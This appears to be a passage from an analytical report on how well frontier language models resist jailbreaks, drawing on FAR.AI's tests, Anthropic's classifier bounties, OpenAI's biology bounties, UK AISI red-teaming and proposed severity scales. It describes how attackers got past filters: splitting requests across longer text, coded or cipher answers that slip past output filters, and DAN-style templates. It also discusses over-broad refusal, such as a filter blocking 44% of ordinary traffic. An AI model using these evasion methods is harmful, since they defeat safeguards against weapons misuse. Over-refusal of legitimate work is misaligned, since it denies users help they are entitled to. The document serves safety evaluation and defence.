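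FAR.AI presents it as a floor. A model that passes might still be insecure, but one that fails is open to attacks that competitors already stop. To meet it, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence:

- filters on inputs and outputs that take the whole conversation into account
- monitors on the model's reasoning and internal signals
- training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions
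- testing against combinations of techniques as well as single prompts

The evidence for layered safeguards is mostly that the companies whose models passed use them. Anthropic has deployed layered classifiers since May 2025 and OpenAI since July 2025, and both had more than a year to improve them. The inference is reasonable, and the biology results on the other two models support it. However, the test didn't switch any layer on or off, so it can't show which layer a company should build first.

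A more serious gap is that the standard does not test harmless requests, so a system that refused every question about chemistry would pass. Fable 5 blocked all 360 harmful requests before writing anything, but a biologist or security engineer deciding whether to use it would also want to know how many legitimate requests it blocks. Adding harmless technical questions would fix this and make the standard harder to meet through overly broad filtering.

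Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic attributed its results to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

Shah is right that a count of jailbreaks doesn't measure severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the industry's proposed rating system, which is modelled on the scores that security teams give to software flaws. It would grade a jailbreak on its scope, the capability it gives the attacker and how easy it is to deploy. FAR.AI measured scope well and ease of discovery roughly, but hardly measured capability. Still, Shah's reply does little to defend Gemini. Each of the 231 expert jailbreaks drew detailed answers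 to at least 54 of 72 requests that the team had chosen for being dangerous, so it would be surprising if all the jailbreaks were minor.

### Newer models

The results describe the four systems as they were in June and July 2026, and other testers have since examined newer models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's tracker showed that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's safeguards therefore still look stronger than Google's, though these average success rates don't show whether any one attack is universal.

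SpaceXAI may have improved more. In August, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from the security vendor F5, agreed with FAR.AI's results. Fable 5 entered F5's ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The newer Grok 4.7 High is third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with 93.3 against 98.0 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. F5's attacks and scoring differ from FAR.AI's, so this high rank doesn't mean that Grok 4.7 would withstand the 385 expert attacks that broke Grok 4.5.

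## Red-team tests and bounties on deployed systems

A skilled attacker working on a live system reads each refusal, guesses what caused it and changes the attack, so the finished jailbreak is tailored to that system and may not work on others. The attacker keeps trying until something works, so a success rate describes this kind of test poorly. Testers instead measure effort as the number of hours or queries people used before breaking the system or giving up.

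The choice of test can change which model looks safest. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found that closed frontier models ranked differently when tested with both single prompts and longer conversations than when tested with either alone.

A low success rate is also less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. Gray Swan measured a 1.4% chance of success per attempt for chemical weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 50 independent attempts, and one who learns from each failure should need fewer.

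### Anthropic's first bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence with two filters. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the output as the model writes it and stops it if it turns harmful. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

To test an early version, Anthropic ran a bounty through the platform HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 26 hours each. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate could be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

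The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score on a list of expected harmful details was at least half that of an answer from a model without safety training. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per jailbreak, depending on how many questions it worked on, and $95,000 in total. Participants learned which of their answers had passed, and they could then try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

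None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report had answers to more than five, and no participant had answers to more than six across all their reports.

Whether this counts as zero universal jailbreaks depends on the criteria. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably works on the vast majority of requests in a domain, but their headline result is for answering all ten requests. At a 75% bar like FAR.AI's, eight out of ten would be enough. Some of the nine best reports may have reached that at the half-detail standard, but none came close at the full-detail standard.

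Requiring an answer to every question also makes the count depend heavily on the hardest one. More than 30 reports were successful on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a slightly different list of questions could have produced a different count.

One report did seem to answer everything, but Sharma and colleagues excluded it because it had benefited from a bug that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Excluding it is reasonable for judging the filters, but for judging the deployed system the count should arguably be one, since an attacker can exploit a flaw in the code around a classifier as well as one in the classifier itself.

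The system was also far too strict to release, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The bounty therefore shows that filters can withstand a lot of human effort when they are this strict.

### How the attackers got their partial successes

The best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Some participants reworded a dangerous question until it sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain many of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores indicate.

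None of the successful attacks used well-known universal techniques, such as a template by Pliny that works on models without such filters, though some participants tried templates like DAN. The most successful participants found attacks that suited this particular system and its grader, which a test that replayed community prompts would have missed.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the bounty's queries on different versions of the system. The table shows how often the queries produced a harmful answer.

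| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input filter | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with both filters | 0.5% |

The first row is low probably because participants had changed the questions so much that even a willing model no longer gave the answer they wanted. Safety training made little difference to these attacks, and the filters stopped most of the remaining attacks. But participants wrote the queries to get past filters, so the second row doesn't show how well someone would do against safety training alone.

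### What people found after the fixed tests

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, focused on chemical weapons, that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. They tested it with fixed attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques held out from the filters' training data. It blocked more than 95% of these, compared with 14% for the model without filters. No technique they tried got the model to answer all ten test questions.

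People later did better against a similar design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounties on four systems. The first, like the earlier system, had separate filters for input and output, and participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to every test question. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. This system and the earlier one weren't identical and covered different subjects, but a high score on fixed attacks had not ruled out universal jailbreaks in this kind of system.

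Attackers had found two general weaknesses in the separate input and output filters. They could scatter a request in pieces through a longer text, which the input filter didn't detect. They could also have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to an output filter that checked the answer without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with a single one, called an exchange classifier, that reads the output together with the input.

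That filter took a lot of compute, so the next two systems ran a lighter check on all traffic and passed only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the final version, the lighter check is a probe that uses the chat model's internal vectors. The table shows the bounty results. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer at least six of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

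| System | Queries | Serious jailbreaks | Of which universal | Serious per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to jailbreak it, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many people took part. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of queries. The refusal rate in the first bounty was 44%, so the low flag rate is probably a bigger achievement than the resistance to jailbreaks.

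The evidence that each version was harder to break than the one before is weaker than it looks in the last column. The first and final systems had 14 serious jailbreaks between them. If both were equally easy to break per query, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final system had at most one of the 14. The final system's advantage over the two-stage version could easily be luck.

Combining the three newer systems gives a firmer result, with eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000. A difference this large in favour of the newer systems would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. However, the systems guarded different models, the bounties paid different rewards, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions over the course of the bounties.

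### What a bounty with no winner rules out

Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every H hours. The chance of finding none in 1,736 hours is then

e^(−1736/H)

This falls to 5% when H is about 580. The final system's result is therefore compatible with one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of work, which is less than four months for one full-time attacker. The same calculation for the first bounty's 4,720 hours gives about 1,580 hours per jailbreak.

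The rate isn't really steady, because attackers differ so much in skill. Participants in the bounty on the two-stage system found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it deserves more attention because it shows directly that a bounty can end with no winner even when the system has universal jailbreaks. Adding up the hours of 183 people also hides how long each of them persisted. A bounty where people give up after 26 hours will miss most jailbreaks that take 100 hours to develop.

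Bounties still have an advantage over a fixed set of attacks, because participants have a financial reason to try ideas that the company never thought of. But $15,000 or $35,000 may not attract the best attackers for long, and anyone with a valuable jailbreak might prefer to keep it.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI also runs bounties for jailbreaks that draw out help with biological weapons. To win, a participant needs a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question in a set. This is close to the strictest sense of a universal template, since the attacker can't use a different trick for each question.

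A prompt that gets an answer to each of ten questions 90% of the time, independently, would get all ten answers in only 35% of runs. A prompt that regularly gets eight or nine would be very useful to an attacker but wouldn't win under a rule that requires all ten. Anthropic's bounties paid for partial success, so they could reveal such prompts.

A winning prompt wouldn't be evidence of transfer, because the participant could have spent weeks fitting it to one OpenAI model.

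A bounty with no announced winner is hard to interpret unless the company also publishes the number of participants, the hours they spent and their partial results. The reporting process matters too. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Developers listen to reports, Gleave says, but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. FAR.AI tests models for many of these developers, so Gleave isn't a detached observer, but an outsider without those contacts would presumably find reporting harder still. If people expect a dispute over severity, some will keep their findings to themselves, and the company's record of reported jailbreaks will make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

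### The UK institute's tests

AISI's red team has reported vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, and helped the developers fix them. In December 2025, Davies said the team had jailbroken every model it had tested.

The time needed to break at least some models had risen sharply. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes and the second in more than seven hours, a roughly 40-fold increase.

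The 10 minutes spent on the first model were mostly the time needed to try an existing jailbreak, because the team used a public attack it already knew. Breaking the second model took far more work, which suggests that the known attacks no longer worked. Much of the improvement may therefore be that attackers had to tailor a prompt to the model instead of reusing an old one. That is real progress, because it stops people who can only copy existing prompts. Davies chose the two models to illustrate the point, so they don't give an average for the industry.

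A model's resistance to attack can vary by subject. On one model, the team needed about five hours for the narrow set of biological requests that the developer had worked hardest to block, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time needed for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models with public weights had improved much less.

This measure uses the team's own time, and the team gets better with practice. A model that takes seven hours today might therefore have taken the same people much longer a year earlier. If so, the increase in hours understates how much the safeguards improved. A newcomer might also need days to find a jailbreak that the institute finds in hours.

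Davies also argued that this progress came from companies' investment in safeguards and not from models getting smarter. The evidence comes from a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. Davies compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The relationship was positive but weak. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

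The other 90% includes noise and differences between the attackers as well as any effect of investment. GPQA is also an imperfect measure of capability, as Davies acknowledged. But the result is evidence against the idea that sufficiently intelligent models will resist jailbreaks without special effort from their developers.

Recognising a single unchanging text is much easier than resisting a person who keeps changing the attack, so a model could improve a lot at the first and only slightly at the second. That could reconcile this finding with the test of one template on 23 models, where reasoning helped most models refuse.

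These times are a year old and predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies thought the field was still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

### Pliny's withheld technique

In July 2026, Pliny announced a technique that supposedly worked on all the flagship models, but withheld the details. The same month, FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though both reports could be right.

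FAR.AI tested combinations of 67 known techniques, and Pliny may have found a new one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says the team tried a representative set of attacks and held some back. It also says an expert who learns from which attacks work could probably find many more.

Pliny might also use one general technique on every model but reword the prompt for each, after seeing how that model responds. FAR.AI sent identical attacks to all four models and didn't revise them, so a technique that needs an hour of skilled fitting per model would work for Pliny and still fail in FAR.AI's test.

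Results also depend on what counts as success. FAR.AI counted only attacks that drew detailed answers to at least three-quarters of the requests in a domain, while a public jailbreaker might count a model as broken after a few forbidden answers on any subject. Davies's gap between five hours and 10 minutes on a single model shows how much easier the looser standard can be to meet.

Pliny's announcement is weak evidence that a single text is universal on every flagship model, because it omits the technique, a list of requests and a success rate. Nothing in FAR.AI's results makes such a text likely. It is much easier to believe that a very skilled person could break each of these models with some version of the same idea, since the institute had broken everything it tested and experts found jailbreaks where Anthropic's bounty had produced none.

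A neutral tester could settle most of this without publishing the technique. Pliny would give the tester the exact text in confidence, and the tester would run it on all the models using FAR.AI's requests and judges. If the text failed on some models, Pliny could then adapt it to them, and the time this took would show how much of the work was fitting the text to particular models.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

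Getting past the safeguards isn't enough if the answer is useless. Researchers call the ability that a model loses under a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax", and usually measure it by asking difficult but permitted questions with and without the jailbreak:

relative loss = (accuracy without − accuracy with) / accuracy without

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two of the attacks that had beaten the older filters reduced the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second, relative losses of 56% and 34%. An attacker who needs a long series of correct instructions would struggle with the first attack.

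Jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models much less. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice tests of biology and other science. Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its performance, but Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost only 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers, including bounty participants and the British and American government institutes. All 28 were templates that could take any question, and 19 used ciphers.

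The main reason seems to be that stronger models are better at reading ciphers. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and that successful decoding correlated closely with correct answers. Jailbreaks in plain language degraded answers much less on every model above Haiku. GCG suffixes barely degraded answers even on Haiku, so their weakness is poor transfer.

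The jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mainly required recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by an average of 40%. The 7.7% figure may therefore underestimate the loss for an attacker who wants help with a whole project.

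Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak on each test. A determined attacker would do something similar, but picking the highest of ten scores on the same questions makes the loss look a little smaller than it is.

More importantly, the 7.7% is an average over all 28 jailbreaks, many of which no longer get past the filters. Zhu and colleagues ran them with 25 harmful biology prompts against Anthropic's latest classifier on three models. The classifier blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time. Some complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. The best of the other handmade templates got through 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced ability by 10% to 14%. Automated adaptive attacks got through almost every time and reduced ability very little.

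The jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses when jailbroken, still gives some protection against fixed ciphers that people write by hand, but Zhu and colleagues are right that a company shouldn't rely on it when arguing that a model is safe to release. They tested only Claude models and all work at Anthropic, though their finding that jailbroken models remain capable does not favor the company.

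### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

A company that receives a jailbreak report can't decide how urgently to respond just from knowing that the jailbreak is universal. A narrow template that reveals a serious flaw in widely used software could be more urgent than one that works on every request but yields only what a search engine would.

Software security teams have a standard for rating flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which considers how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modeled its draft scale for jailbreaks on CVSS and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

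Anthropic's scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Graders add up a jailbreak's scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of turning it into a working attack, and discoverability. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can do with their existing tools is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Graders can raise that level, for example when the company has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

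Because the scores are added together, a jailbreak can be rated serious without being universal. One that works on a single software flaw gets zero for breadth but can earn points in other categories, and graders can raise its level if the flaw is important enough. This seems better than requiring universality, though it relies heavily on the graders' judgement.

The level also depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would get CJS-0. By the same logic, a jailbreak of one model becomes less severe once a less protected model gives equally good help to anyone who asks.

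The criteria that Ferreira lists for the Frontier Model Forum's proposal correspond closely to Anthropic's, except that discoverability is not among them.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival to Anthropic's scale that directly measures transfer between models. It scores a jailbreak's "blast radius", which depends on how many models and companies the jailbreak affects, and separately scores how easily an attacker can reuse it for other requests. None of the scores on Anthropic's scale, including breadth, directly measures transfer between models.

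Anthropic's approach makes sense for a company fixing its own product, since it doesn't matter much to that company whether a competitor has the same problem. A government or an industry body would also want to know how many companies' models the attack works on, because those companies would need a warning.

Pliny's technique would be an awkward case for either scheme. If it works as announced, its reach would be about as wide as possible. On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. Publishing the technique could therefore raise its severity rating even if it worked no better than before.
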